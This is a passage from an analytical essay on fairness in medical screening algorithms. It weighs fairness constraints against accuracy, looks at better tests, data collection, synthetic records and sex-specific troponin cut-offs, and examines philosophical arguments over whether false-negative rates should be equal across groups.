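In the health evaluation, the constrained models were 7 to 13 percentage points less accurate than the original models, but Narla points out that the two sets also differed in how their thresholds were set. The original models used the software's standard threshold, while the program chose thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, which generally means flagging far more people when an outcome is rare. That change would probably have reduced accuracy even without a fairness constraint. Isolating the constraint's effect would require a comparison with unconstrained models that also maximized balanced accuracy.

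Such a change can be large. In the lending data, one model originally predicted default almost three times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. After the adjustment, the rates were nearly equal, at about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from under 4%.

### Do equal miss rates have a cost in practice?

Some researchers have concluded that fairness requires almost no loss of accuracy. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2021), Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani studied programs in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that could help only a limited number of people. Adjusting the selection after training made it substantially fairer without sacrificing accuracy. In medicine, Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026) presents the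 skin cancer and glaucoma results as proof that AI can close the gap without losing accuracy, but calls the remaining gap in skin cancer a significant risk.

The policy results are compatible with the theory. Where risk varies continuously, swapping people just above a cutoff for people just below it changes the total benefit very little, but this isn't true of A and B.

The medical studies with the smallest performance losses mostly narrowed the gap without closing it, and the last steps toward equality typically reduce performance the most. Yang and colleagues are an exception, since some of their models closed the gap at a similar AUC. But their fairer models tended to have larger calibration gaps and lower F1 scores, so part of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from relying on AUC.

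Whether reducing disparities lowers AUC also depends on the diagnostic task. *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis* reports tests of the same fairness methods on several diseases. For detecting COVID-19, the methods reduced disparities between groups defined by two attributes but lowered AUC. For detecting abnormalities on chest X-rays, they reduced disparities while AUC stayed about the same.

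Faulty test labels are another possible explanation, and they can make the loss of accuracy look larger or smaller than it is. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that such labels make it look larger. In the COMPAS data, the recorded outcome is rearrest, which depends on policing as well as on what people do. A constrained model may predict rearrest less accurately than an unconstrained one but predict who commits crimes more accurately. This is hard to confirm because, as they acknowledge, reliable data on who commits crimes don't exist.

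In medicine, the effect could be large. In an earlier example, doctors missed 60% of the sick people in B, and a model trained on their records flagged nobody there. Suppose a constraint makes the model flag B's 1,000 higher-risk members. The records list 92 of them as sick and 908 as healthy, so at a 10% threshold the change appears to lose 9 net cases. But 230 are actually sick and 770 are healthy, so the change gains 144 net cases.

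Bad records can also hide the harm a constraint does. In another example, doctors tested only B's higher-risk members, so the recorded miss rate was 0% in B and 18% in A. If a clinic flagged a random 82% of those members instead of all of them, the recorded rates would be equal, but B's true miss rate would rise from 54% to 62%, and the true gap would widen from 36 to 44 points.

This explanation doesn't fit the skin cancer results well, because biopsy, other examinations, follow-up or expert consensus had confirmed the diagnoses. More likely, the standard model was weak and left mistakes for the constraint to correct. A fairer test would start with a well-tuned, recalibrated standard model, fix the threshold in advance and count the missed cases and false alarms in every group. The experiments on heart attacks and strokes by Pfohl and colleagues came closer to this than most, and no constrained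 model outperformed the standard one.

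## Narrowing the gap with better measurements, more data or group-aware models

A clinic that applies a fairness constraint still has only its existing measurements to work with. In group B, 9,000 people share a risk score of 3%, and no threshold can separate the 270 who are sick from the rest, though a further test might. Suppose a new blood test, combined with the existing measurements, separates B's risks as sharply as A's, so that 1,000 people have a 41% risk and 9,000 have a 1% risk. At the 10% threshold, both groups then have a false-negative rate of 18%. Among all 20,000 people, the clinic finds 820 cases and raises 1,180 false alarms. If nine false alarms cancel one case found, the net total is about 689 cases, up from 489.

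No choice of threshold achieves this. Flagging more people in B also found 820 cases, but with about six times as many false alarms.

### Who should take the new test?

The new test moves people in both directions. Of the 1,000 people in B who had a 23% risk, 550 go up to 41% and 450 drop to 1%. Of the 9,000 who had a 3% risk, 450 go up to 41% and the rest drop to 1%. Almost all the newly found cases are among those last 450 people, so the clinic has to test thousands of people it would otherwise have sent home. It could save money by testing only part of the group:

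| Who in B takes the new test | Cases found in B | False alarms in B | False-negative rate in B | Net cases in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 230 | 770 | 54% | 144 |
| The 1,000 at higher risk | 226 | 324 | 55% | 189 |
| The 9,000 at lower risk | 414 | 1,036 | 17% | 299 |
| Everyone | 410 | 590 | 18% | 344 |

Testing everyone takes 50 tests for each net case gained, which is worthwhile only if the new test is less than about a fifth as burdensome as a needless follow-up. Testing only the 1,000 people at higher risk is more efficient, at 22 tests per net case, but it mainly spares healthy people a follow-up test. It leaves B's miss rate unchanged and does not narrow the gap.

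A new measurement can also widen a gap. If a new scan found every case in A and no extra cases in B, the gap would grow from 36 to 54 points, although nobody would be worse off.

Better measurements reduce the error that no model could remove using the existing ones. They are the wrong remedy if a model misses group B's cases because it was trained on too few of them, or because it applies a rule that suits only group A.

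### Collecting more records

When cases from one group are scarce, a developer has to decide whose records to collect next. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score called AEquity, which the developer can calculate from a small pilot sample.

For chest X-rays, the pilot sample was 1,024 images, half from Black patients and half from White patients. The researchers trained a small network to compress and reconstruct the features a larger model had extracted from the images. They tracked how the small network's error fell as they used more images. The score estimates how many images the network needs before its learning levels off, so a higher score means a group is harder to learn. They calculated it for each diagnosis in each group, then for both groups together. If pooling the groups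 doesn't make learning harder, the developer collects equal numbers of images from both. If it does, the developer concentrates on collecting images from the group with the higher score.

The researchers then built training sets of 30,000 images and compared them with ordinary collection. They report that the difference in AUC between White and Black patients shrank by 29 to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. These are six of the nine results:

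| Diagnosis | AUC before (White / Black) | AUC after (White / Black) | Reported reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.76 / 0.76 | 96.5% |
| Atelectasis | 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 91% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 60% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 60% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 49% |
| Consolidation | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 29% |

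The results for atelectasis and fluid in the lungs are what a developer would hope for. The largest percentage reduction was for an enlarged heart, but the original gap was only about 0.01. For pneumonia, the gap shrank because the model got worse for White patients, and for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), the model got worse for both groups. So collecting more data from one group can also narrow a gap by making the model worse, at least when the total is fixed and more images from that group mean fewer from the other.

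The benefit was also much smaller with a better model. When Gulamali and colleagues used a larger network, the pneumothorax gap fell from 7.4 to 7.0 points, with slightly lower AUCs in both groups, and the consolidation gap stayed at about 5 points. For four of the nine diagnoses, the recommended mix of patients was the same as ordinary collection would have produced.

The main result for missed cases is that the disparity in false-negative rate between Black patients on Medicaid and White patients fell by 33%. The reported disparity in sensitivity fell by only 14%. Sensitivity is one minus the false-negative rate, so both gaps should have shrunk by the same percentage. The researchers may have measured each gap relative to a group's own rate. Either way, the 33% doesn't give a number of missed cases.

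They also tried the method on survey data used to predict who would die. Their published procedure would have prioritized adding records of White people, based on the scores they report (7.0 for White people and 6.6 for Black people), but they prioritized Black people. The gap in AUC fell by up to 80%. They had also switched from predicting death within one year to predicting it within five, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the score.

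AEquity may be more useful as a check on labels. In the data on patients chosen for extra help, the scores of high-risk Black and White patients differed clearly when the label was total health care costs, but not significantly when it was the number of active chronic conditions, which is the better measure of need. Similar scores don't prove that a label is right, since doctors could overlook the same disease in both groups, but a large difference is an early warning that is easy to get. Fixing the problem then requires new labels, which take experts' time.

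More records can't reduce irreducible error, so the clinic would still miss the 270 cases in B however many a developer collected there. It is therefore worth fitting a learning curve before paying for more data. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that collecting data is expensive and that seeking out patients from a group with a long history of mistreatment raises ethical concerns. They suggest that easier regulatory approval might offset some of the cost.

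### Artificial records

Generating artificial hospital records is cheaper than collecting real ones. *Improving medical machine learning models with generative balancing for equity and excellence* (Theodorou, Danek and colleagues, 2025) describes FairPlay, which uses the same kind of network as a language model to learn what hospital records look like for each combination of group and outcome. FairPlay then generates artificial records until every combination has as many records as the most common one. Developers train their models on the real and artificial records together.

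The researchers tested the method by predicting deaths in the hospital with five kinds of model and two American databases, eICU, which holds 164,864 records from many hospitals, and MIMIC-IV, which contributed 190,252 from Boston. Balancing only the outcomes raised the average F1 score from 0.376 to 0.457 in eICU and from 0.296 to 0.329 in MIMIC-IV. Balancing groups as well improved F1 in every group. In eICU, the average F1 score of the smaller age groups rose from 77% of the largest group's to 104%. Differences by race and insurance in MIMIC-IV barely changed.

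AUC did not improve, so the models ranked patients about as well as before. F1 most likely rose because balancing the data effectively lowered the threshold for flagging a patient. About 9% of the eICU records end in death. Making deaths half of the training data multiplies every patient's predicted odds of death by about ten (0.91/0.09), so someone with a real risk of 9% gets a score of 50%. If the software flags everyone who scores above 50%, balancing the data has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 9%.

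Balancing the groups works in a similar way. Suppose 5% of patients die in one group and 15% in another, and the model can tell the groups apart. After balancing, deaths make up half of each group's training records, so a score of 50% corresponds to a real risk of 5% in the first group and 15% in the second. The developer has in effect set a separate threshold for each group, with all the drawbacks described earlier, and the scores are no longer calibrated.

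Some of the results support this reading. In eICU, discarding records until the outcomes were balanced raised F1 to 0.442, close to FairPlay's 0.457. For random forests, both methods raised the score from 0.272 to 0.487. In MIMIC-IV, however, discarding records worked very badly, so adding artificial records is clearly the better way to balance the data there. Theodorou and colleagues see an advantage in hospitals not having to adjust a threshold. They also accept earlier findings that generated data can't improve both fairness and measures such as AUC unless it brings in additional data or the original models were weak.

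Artificial records may make a model more stable when it is trained on few real cases, and they spare a hospital the expense of recruiting patients. But they contain only what the generator learned from the original records. If those records include 20 cases from a small group, 2,000 artificial cases will repeat whatever was unusual about the 20.

### Telling the model which group a patient belongs to

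Some gaps arise because the same measurements imply different risks in different groups, but the model gives both groups the same score. In the earlier scan example, patients with the finding all scored 6.6%, even though the risk in the small group was 30%, so the clinic missed 30 cases there. Adding group membership to the model fixes this without a new test, because the clinic then flags everyone in the small group who has the finding.

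When the diabetes model that Coots and colleagues studied leaves out race and ethnicity, it understates the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overstates it for White patients. The researchers added ten other facts about the patients, including waist size, family history, income and health insurance, but the scores were still wrong in the same directions.

Yet correcting the scores was worth only about $1.50 per person, because it changed few recommendations, and most of those were for people near the threshold. Asian patients gained the most, and White patients gained about $1.60 each because fewer of them took an unnecessary test. Black and Hispanic patients gained five cents or less.

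Adding race probably doesn't narrow the gap in missed cases here, either. Asian patients with a race-blind score of 1% had a real risk of about 2%, and White patients with a score of 2% had a real risk of just under 1.5%. If the same ratios hold at the 1.5% threshold, a race-blind model would mean that Asian patients would be tested once their real risk reached about 3%, and White patients once theirs reached about 1.1%. Those figures are close to the thresholds that would equalize miss rates, 2.5% and 0.9%. By contrast, a race-aware model with a single threshold misses a larger share of White patients' cases. As with the scan and the two age groups, better information improves the decisions but seems to open a gap.

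The main drawback of a race-aware model is the social harm it may cause. Critics worry that using race to predict disease encourages doctors to think of races as biologically distinct and stigmatizes people who are already marginalized. It may also make patients trust their doctors less. Coots and colleagues conclude that if such concerns are important, the small clinical benefit of including race may not justify it. Others reply that leaving race out could worsen the disparities that critics care about.

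The case for leaving race out is reasonably strong for diabetes, because the follow-up is a cheap blood test and almost nobody loses much. It rests on some simplifications, such as assuming that finding diabetes is equally valuable in every group. It also doesn't carry over to scarce treatments. Several hospitals have stopped adjusting estimates of kidney function for race, partly from concern that the adjustment pushed Black patients down the list for transplants. Because organs are rationed, an error in either direction can do a patient great harm. Coots and colleagues say their argument might not apply to transplants.

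### One blood test, two cut-offs

Doctors already use different cut-offs for women and men in the troponin test, one of the most common emergency tests. Damaged heart muscle releases the protein troponin into the blood, so a high level suggests a heart attack. The usual cut-off is the 99th percentile, the level that 99% of healthy people don't exceed. For one widely used test, it is 34 nanograms per liter for men and 16 for women, or 26 if both sexes share one cut-off.

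A single cut-off of 26 therefore flags more than 1% of healthy men and less than 1% of healthy women. Separate cut-offs equalize these false-positive rates at 1%. They also flag women whose troponin is high for a woman but would be normal for a man.

If a troponin level of 20 indicates more danger in a woman than in a man, separate troponin cut-offs for women and men may amount to one threshold on risk. This differs from giving the two groups different thresholds on the same risk score, because troponin is a raw measurement. A group-aware model would learn from the data that the same troponin level means a different risk in each group.

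The High-STEACS trial introduced sex-specific cut-offs in ten Scottish hospitals. Lee, Ferry and colleagues (2019), in *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*, report the results for women and men separately. The trial included 48,282 patients with a suspected heart attack or a related condition, 47% of them women. At first, doctors saw only the results of an older test with a single cut-off of 40 or 50, depending on the hospital. The hospitals then switched, at randomly assigned times, to a more sensitive test with cut-offs of 16 and 34. Laboratories ran both tests throughout, so the researchers could see whom each would flag:

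| | Older test, one cut-off | New test, two cut-offs | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with heart-muscle damage | 3,521 (16%) | 4,991 (22%) | 42% |
| Men with heart-muscle damage | 5,068 (20%) | 5,369 (21%) | 6% |

The change identified about five times as many additional women as men, and left almost the same share of women and men flagged. Among the 1,270 newly identified women whose diagnosis the reviewing doctors could settle, 32% had had a classic heart attack, which starts in a coronary artery. Another 15% had had a heart attack brought on by a different illness that left the heart short of oxygen, and 53% had heart damage from something other than a heart attack.

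The trial changed the test and the cut-offs together, so it can't show how many of these women the new test would have found with a single cut-off. The effect of sex-specific cut-offs also depends on the test. *Sex-Specific Cut-Offs for High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin* (2019) reports that in a study of 2,734 patients, which measured a different form of troponin, sex-specific cut-offs changed the diagnosis of two women and one man.

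### When the cut-off defines the disease

Whether the old approach missed these women depends on the definition of a case. International guidelines use troponin to define heart-muscle damage, so changing the cut-off changes both the test result and the label. A woman with a level of 20 doesn't have heart-muscle damage under a single cut-off of 26, so she doesn't count as a false negative. She does have it if the cut-off is 16, and the single cut-off then misses her. The 42% increase therefore can't be read as a fall in the false-negative rate.

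International guidelines published in August 2026 now use sex-specific limits to define heart-muscle damage (Nedungadi, 2026, *Top Things to Know*). The task force's reason was that uniform cut-offs systematically under-recognize the damage in women (HCPLive, 2026). In 2019, most health systems still used a single cut-off. A classifier trained on their records would learn that a woman with a level of 20 is healthy, even though the labels followed the rules of the time.

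Checking whether the new definition is better requires an outcome that doesn't depend on troponin cut-offs alone, and what later happened to the patients comes closest. In the Scottish trial, 13% of the newly identified women had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year, compared with 2% of women below the cut-off. The figures for men were 14% and 3%. Women with levels between 16 and 26, whom a single cut-off would have missed, had about the same risk as the other newly identified women. In an earlier study, *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* (2015), 25% of the women whose heart attacks only the new approach detected had died or had another heart attack within a year, compared with 4% of women without a heart attack. The lower cut-off does seem to identify women at serious risk.

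### More diagnoses, but no better outcomes

Finding these women did not measurably help them. Before the hospitals switched, 18% of all women with heart-muscle damage by the new definition had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year, compared with 17% afterward. Adjusted for differences between the patients, however, the rate was 11% higher after the switch, with a margin of error from 8% lower to 33% higher. For men, the raw figures were 18% and 15%, and the adjusted difference was not quite significant.

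Lee and colleagues think the main reason may be that treatment didn't follow. After the switch, 15% of women with heart-muscle damage had a procedure to reopen or bypass a blocked artery, up from 10%, but 34% of men did. Some of that difference is justified, because more of the women had damage that such procedures can't fix. But even among patients with classic heart attacks, 35% of women had a procedure, compared with 57% of men. The procedures also appeared to help women less than men, but that comparison may be misleading because doctors chose whom to treat. The women were also older on average and more likely to die of something else.

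The threshold formula assumes that finding a case brings a benefit, and in this trial that benefit was apparently small for women. A cardiologist quoted in TCTMD's *Sex-Specific Troponin Cutoffs Find Many More Women With Myocardial Injury* said that telling doctors who is at higher risk achieves little unless they then do something to lower that risk. *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* reports a similar result from Sweden, where sex-specific cut-offs raised the number of diagnosed heart attacks by about a tenth in 12,489 patients, with no major effect on outcomes.

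Separate cut-offs for women and men raise few privacy concerns, since hospitals already record patients' sex, but they lead to more care. The share of women with heart-muscle damage who had an X-ray examination of their coronary arteries rose from 18% to 26%, and their typical hospital stay lengthened from 71 to 79 hours. The CODE-MI trial is designed to compare a lower cut-off for women directly with a single cut-off for everyone, and one of its questions is whether the extra care is worth the money. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Hs-cTn* lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting.

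## Should false-negative rates be equal?

With the measurements it already has, a clinic can equalize the miss rates of groups A and B only by missing more of A's cases, flagging thousands of low-risk people in B, or doing some of both. That might still be right if sick people in B are entitled to the same chance of a diagnosis as sick people in A. The argument that they are has four premises:

- Sick people have an equal claim to a diagnosis, whatever group they belong to.
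- A group's false-negative rate measures how well a screening program meets that claim.
- If the program meets the claim less well in one group than in another, the difference needs a justification.
- Better results overall are not enough to justify it.

If all four are true, unequal false-negative rates are unfair unless there is some reason for them besides efficiency.

### Support for the premises

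Few people would deny that the sick have an equal claim to a diagnosis. Finding a disease early helps people because they are sick, and their sex or race doesn't make that help less important. (A treatment may work less well in one group, but then the reason for treating people differently is how much they stand to gain.)

The link between this claim and the false-negative rate needs more defense. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines a medical test given to 100 members of each of two groups, the Greens and the Blues:

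| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 66 | 38 |
| Sick people the test misses | 6 (9%) | 22 (58%) |
| Healthy people the test flags | 20 (59%) | 5 (8%) |
| Share of flagged people who are sick | 75% | 76% |

A positive result means almost the same thing in both groups, so a doctor can be equally confident in it. Hellman argues that this kind of equality matters mainly for what to believe. What to do depends on the harm each mistake would cause. If a bat gets into a baby's room, a pediatrician may recommend rabies shots even though she thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies, because the disease is fatal if untreated. Fairness is mostly about what people do to each other, so errors matter more to it than the reliability of a positive result. A sick Blue is six times as likely as a sick Green to go home without a diagnosis, and equally reliable positive results don't help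 that person.

Hellman compares error rates with standards of proof to show why unequal rates need a justification. If a court convicted White defendants only when their guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, but Black defendants when they were probably guilty, it would be weighing the same mistakes differently by race. Unequal error rates may be a sign that a program does something similar. They may also mean that its data are wrong, or that it compounds an earlier injustice by treating people worse because they suffered it. Hellman therefore sees unequal rates as a reason to spend money on better data.

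Hellman also has an example that bears on efficiency. An exam gives low grades to many well-prepared men, which helps unprepared men who never took it, because they face less competition for jobs. That benefit doesn't make the exam fair to the men who took it. The problem is starker in screening. When the clinic could test only 1,000 people, it did the most good overall by testing nobody in B, but a sick member of B could reasonably want a better justification than the total benefit.

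Hellman does not require equal rates. She treats unequal error rates only as evidence of unfairness, because they also depend on people far from the threshold. She prefers to measure the false-positive rate divided by the false-negative rate. This ratio is about 0.35 in A and 0.15 in B, although the clinic gives the two errors the same relative weight for everyone.

This is also a problem for the idea that the false-negative rate measures how well a program meets people's claims. In an earlier example, A's rate rose from 18% to 32% only because more low-risk people joined the program, even though the program treated the original members no worse.

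### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that even a perfectly fair predictor can have unequal error rates. In his thought experiment, everyone receives a coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms, also at random. The coins are weighted, and each has a label that correctly states its chance of landing heads. The predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Suppose that the coins land exactly in proportion to their labels:

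| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with a 12.5% chance | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with a 40% chance |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Heads that the predictor misses | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Tails that it predicts as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The false-negative rate is four times as high in Room 2. Yet the predictor uses the one relevant fact about each person and ignores the room, and no other method would do better on average. Hedden concludes that fairness can't require equal false-negative rates. The predictor also violates nine of the ten other statistical standards he considers, all except calibration within groups. Groups A and B resemble the two rooms because prevalence is equal but the scores are more informative in one group.

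The example refutes a strict rule that rates must be equal, but a gap may still need a justification. The gap between the rooms is justified because chance alone decided who got which coin and who went to which room. We can't assume this about groups of patients. Hedden acknowledges that race and gender, unlike the rooms, affect people's lives and have been grounds for oppression. He also accepts that unequal error rates can be some evidence of unfairness.

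Hedden's conclusion is about predictions, and a fair prediction can still lead to an unfair decision or add to an existing injustice. Even then, the best remedy may be to change something other than the predictions. Hedden compares this to a city that charges people for driving at rush hour, which is hardest on poorer drivers. The city could exempt them, but it might be better to keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners. Similarly, a clinic could keep its threshold and pay for a better test for B.

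Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the example doesn't carry over to most predictions about people. Tossing a coin many times reveals its bias, but a 50-year-old lives the next ten years only once, so any estimate of that person's risk of dying of cancer has to come from data on other people. They think there is something wrong with judging a person this way, as when an insurer charges a careful driver more because others of the same age have accidents. Good consequences can justify it, but perhaps only if the harm from errors falls proportionately on different groups. Equal error rates might be one way to ensure that.

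This reply is weaker in medicine than in insurance or criminal justice. Almost every diagnosis relies on what doctors have learned from other patients. Viganò and colleagues accept that an emergency doctor should use group statistics if doing so makes a patient more likely to survive. They claim only that Hedden hasn't ruled out equal error rates as a requirement. If using other people's data wrongs the members of B, giving them thousands of needless tests is a poor way to make up for it.

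Lazar and Stone give a more useful reply in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023). They agree that the predictor is fair in Hedden's example, where nothing is at stake and the gap has an innocent statistical cause. In many real cases, they argue, neither is true. Cameras, medical research and other tools for understanding the world tend to work better for people who are already better off. A model is therefore just, in their view, only if its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups can't improve without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones.

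On this view, how unjust a gap is depends on its cause and on whether anyone could have avoided it. If B's disease is harder to detect for biological reasons that nobody can do much about, the gap may involve little or no injustice. If researchers designed the scan around A's bodies and an affordable alternative exists, the injustice is serious, especially when a powerful organization such as a national health service runs the program. Lazar and Stone also recommend testing a model at a range of reasonable thresholds, so that its developers don't choose the threshold for the clinic.

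### The same risk, the same test

Corbett-Davies and Goel defend a different idea of equality, in which a clinic estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and treats people with similar risks similarly. One argument for this is that the clinic doesn't know who is sick when it decides whom to test, so it can only act on the evidence it has about each person.

The diabetes example shows the appeal of this view. The thresholds that equalize miss rates there are 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients, so a White patient with a 1% risk would get a blood test but an Asian patient with a 2% risk would not. The Asian patient could fairly complain that someone at half the risk was tested, and equal miss rates would be a poor answer to that complaint.

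The interests of B's lower-risk members support the same view. Suppose all 9,000 people with a 3% risk agree with the clinic that one missed case is as bad as nine false alarms. None of them can tell in advance who is sick, so each would choose to skip the follow-up test. Flagging them to equalize the miss rates would go against each person's interests, as far as anyone could tell beforehand.

However, a 3% risk depends on what the clinic has measured as well as on the person's body. The new blood test in the previous section showed that 450 of those 9,000 people had a 41% risk and the rest a 1% risk. Before the test, treating equal risks equally meant treating all 9,000 alike. In A, the existing measurements already separated people this well. If that is because researchers had mainly studied A, a single threshold gives B a higher miss rate because researchers neglected B.

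Corbett-Davies and Goel recognize that estimates can be unfair in this way. They warn that a developer can disadvantage a group by leaving out an important predictor, even by accident, and that checking calibration won't reveal it. They recommend improving the estimates instead of constraining the error rates. That seems right, but it makes their rule incomplete. A clinic can use the rule to decide whom to test given its scores, but not to decide how much to spend on better scores or whose scores to improve first.

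Whether B's members have a right to better scores is also debatable. Hellman doubts that people have a general right to the most accurate method available. In another of her examples, an exam measures men's knowledge less reliably than women's. This could help men if unprepared men get good grades, so it matters which mistakes the exam makes. By that standard, B has grounds for complaint. Because B's measurements are less informative, the classifier misses a larger share of sick people in B than in A, and it also flags a larger share of healthy people (8.1% against 6.2%).

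When resources are limited, even supporters of the equal-risk view allow for other goals. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a program that pays for rides to court, so that fewer people miss their hearings and end up in jail. Black residents lived farther from the court, so their rides cost more. Spending the budget as efficiently as possible led to 730 additional court appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving them half of the rides reduced the total to 710. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say there is no single correct choice. Someone who would accept 20 fewer appearances for a more even distribution already agrees that fairness can depend on more than efficiency.

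### Making one group worse off

At a 10% threshold, equalizing the miss rates of A and B with the least overall loss means missing 180 more of A's cases, which does nothing for B. If equality is valuable in itself, this change is an improvement in at least one respect. Many philosophers find that implausible, and their objection is known as the leveling-down objection.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply the objection to fairness-constrained training. Developers commonly define fairness as a smaller gap between groups, and try to keep as much accuracy as they can. A method can meet that definition without benefiting anyone, and many narrow the gap by making every group worse off, as in several of the experiments described earlier. Mittelstadt and colleagues think the field has adopted a strict form of egalitarianism by default, without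 defending it. They propose "leveling up" instead, by setting minimum rates that a system must reach for every group.

An egalitarian can reply that equality is only one value among several, so the 180 extra missed cases may outweigh it. That is reasonable, but it gives the clinic no reason to level down. An egalitarian can also argue that the gap is disrespectful because the clinic knowingly gives B worse service, but missing more cases in A would not show respect for B's patients.

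A better defense builds on Hardt and colleagues' point about incentives and treats leveling down as a threat. If a developer couldn't sell a classifier until its miss rates were equal, it would have a reason to study B. But a clinic that used the leveled-down classifier in the meantime would miss more sick patients in A because the developer had neglected B. A fine or a deadline would put the burden on the developer instead.

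When the clinic had only 1,000 tests, equalizing the rates made A worse off and lowered the total benefit, but B gained. The leveling-down objection therefore doesn't apply to that case, although someone might still think the loss too large.

The objection also exposes a weakness in the original argument, which began with sick people's claim to a diagnosis. Missing more cases in A does nothing to meet that claim. The premises give the clinic a reason to find more of B's cases, but they support equal rates only when equalizing the rates helps find those cases.

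### What other standards would require

Several standards could replace equal rates. This table applies them to A and B, using the existing measurements and a 10% threshold. The 5-point tolerance and the 70% minimum are only examples.

| Standard | What the clinic would have to do | False-negative rates (A / B) | Net cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false-negative rates | Flag 439 fewer people in A | 54% / 54% | 338 |
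| A gap of at most 5 points | Flag 378 fewer people in A | 49% / 54% | 359 |
| Same threshold on risk | Nothing | 18% / 54% | 489 |
| Calibration within groups | Nothing | 18% / 54% | 489 |
| Highest net benefit for the worst-off group | Nothing | 18% / 54% | 489 |
| Highest sensitivity for the worst-off group | Flag everyone | 0% / 0% | −1,111 |
| Sensitivity of at least 70% in every group | Flag 4,000 more people in B | 18% / 30% | 178 |

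Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, recommend minimizing the total harm from both kinds of error while keeping the differences between groups' false-negative rates within a small tolerance. This is easier to achieve than exact equality, and it requires whoever runs the program to say how much worse one error is than the other. It does little for A and B, because leveling down is still how the clinic meets the standard with the least total harm.

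Calibration is worth having, but it is a weak standard of fairness, since even the classifier that misses 54% of B's cases meets it. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, show that ordinary training often produces calibration within groups. Some philosophers doubt that fairness requires it. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people don't think a lack of calibration makes a hiring process unfairly biased, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

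Putting the worst-off group first avoids leveling down, but what it requires depends heavily on how the clinic measures performance. If the clinic uses sensitivity alone, which Zietlow and colleagues warned against, it should flag everyone. If it uses net benefit, it already does as well for B as the existing scores allow.

A minimum sensitivity never requires the clinic to miss more of A's cases, and it is easy to explain to patients, but the right level is hard to choose. B's sensitivity is already 46%, so a minimum of 45% would change nothing. A minimum of 70% would find 120 more cases in B but raise 3,880 more false alarms, and by the clinic's own weighing B would then be better off with no screening. A sensible minimum has to reflect what is achievable in each group. If the test can't reach it in one group with an acceptable number of false alarms, looking for a new test is better than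 lowering the threshold.

The new blood test lowers B's miss rate to A's 18%, so the clinic can now meet the equal-rates standard, the 5-point tolerance and the 70% minimum without leveling down or adding false alarms. Putting the worst-off group first is a reason to adopt the test, because the test raises B's net benefit, but calibration is not, since the scores are calibrated with or without it.

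Any standard that compares groups also depends on which groups the clinic chooses. Suppose each of four groups has 100 cases, and a classifier misses 10 among younger men, 10 among older women, 30 among older men and 30 among younger women. The miss rate is 20% for men, women, younger people and older people, but 30% for younger women and 10% for older women. Wu and colleagues note that combining a few characteristics can produce hundreds of groups. Most would contain too few cases to measure a miss rate, let alone equalize it.

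### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute depends on whom the false alarms harm. If the clinic lowers B's threshold, healthy members of B go through the extra tests. It is then misleading to say the objection puts efficiency ahead of fairness to B, since the people harmed are also in B. If tests are scarce, though, moving them to B harms sick people in A. The question is then one of fairness between groups, and the claim that efficiency isn't enough is much more convincing.

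Making errors less harmful can also narrow the disagreement. Hellman endorses a proposal to give defendants with high risk scores support instead of detention, because a false positive would then do much less harm. The equivalent in screening is a quicker or less painful follow-up test. If the follow-up were harmless enough to justify a threshold of 3%, proponents of the equal-risk view would also flag everyone in B, and all the missed cases would be in A. The program would then be unfair to A under a strict rule of equal rates, even though A's patients would be no worse off than before and those missed would all have had a 1% risk.

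People also disagree about whether the cause of a gap matters. A strict rule of equal rates applies whatever the cause. Lazar and Stone think the cause largely determines how serious the injustice is, and Hellman thinks it deserves investigation. But her worry about compounding injustice applies differently in medicine than in criminal justice. An accurate score helps to keep defendants in jail if poverty or discrimination has made them more likely to reoffend, but it gets patients a follow-up test if the same things have made them more likely to be sick. Screening is more likely to compound an injustice when past neglect has left doctors with poor measurements for a group. The group's sick members then get low scores because nobody worked out how to recognize their disease.

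The remaining disagreement is over how much to spend on better measurement. If no better test exists, there is little reason to move B's threshold away from the level that serves its members best. If one exists, the clinic has to explain why it doesn't use it, and cost may be a good reason. Giving the blood test to all 10,000 members of B gains 200 net cases. Suppose the same money could gain 250 in A. Someone who cares only about the total would spend it on A, while someone who gives priority to the worse-served group would spend it on B if a case found there counts for at least 1.25 times as much as one found in A. Lazar and Stone's principle favors B unless the loss to A is disproportionate, but they don't say how large a loss would be disproportionate.
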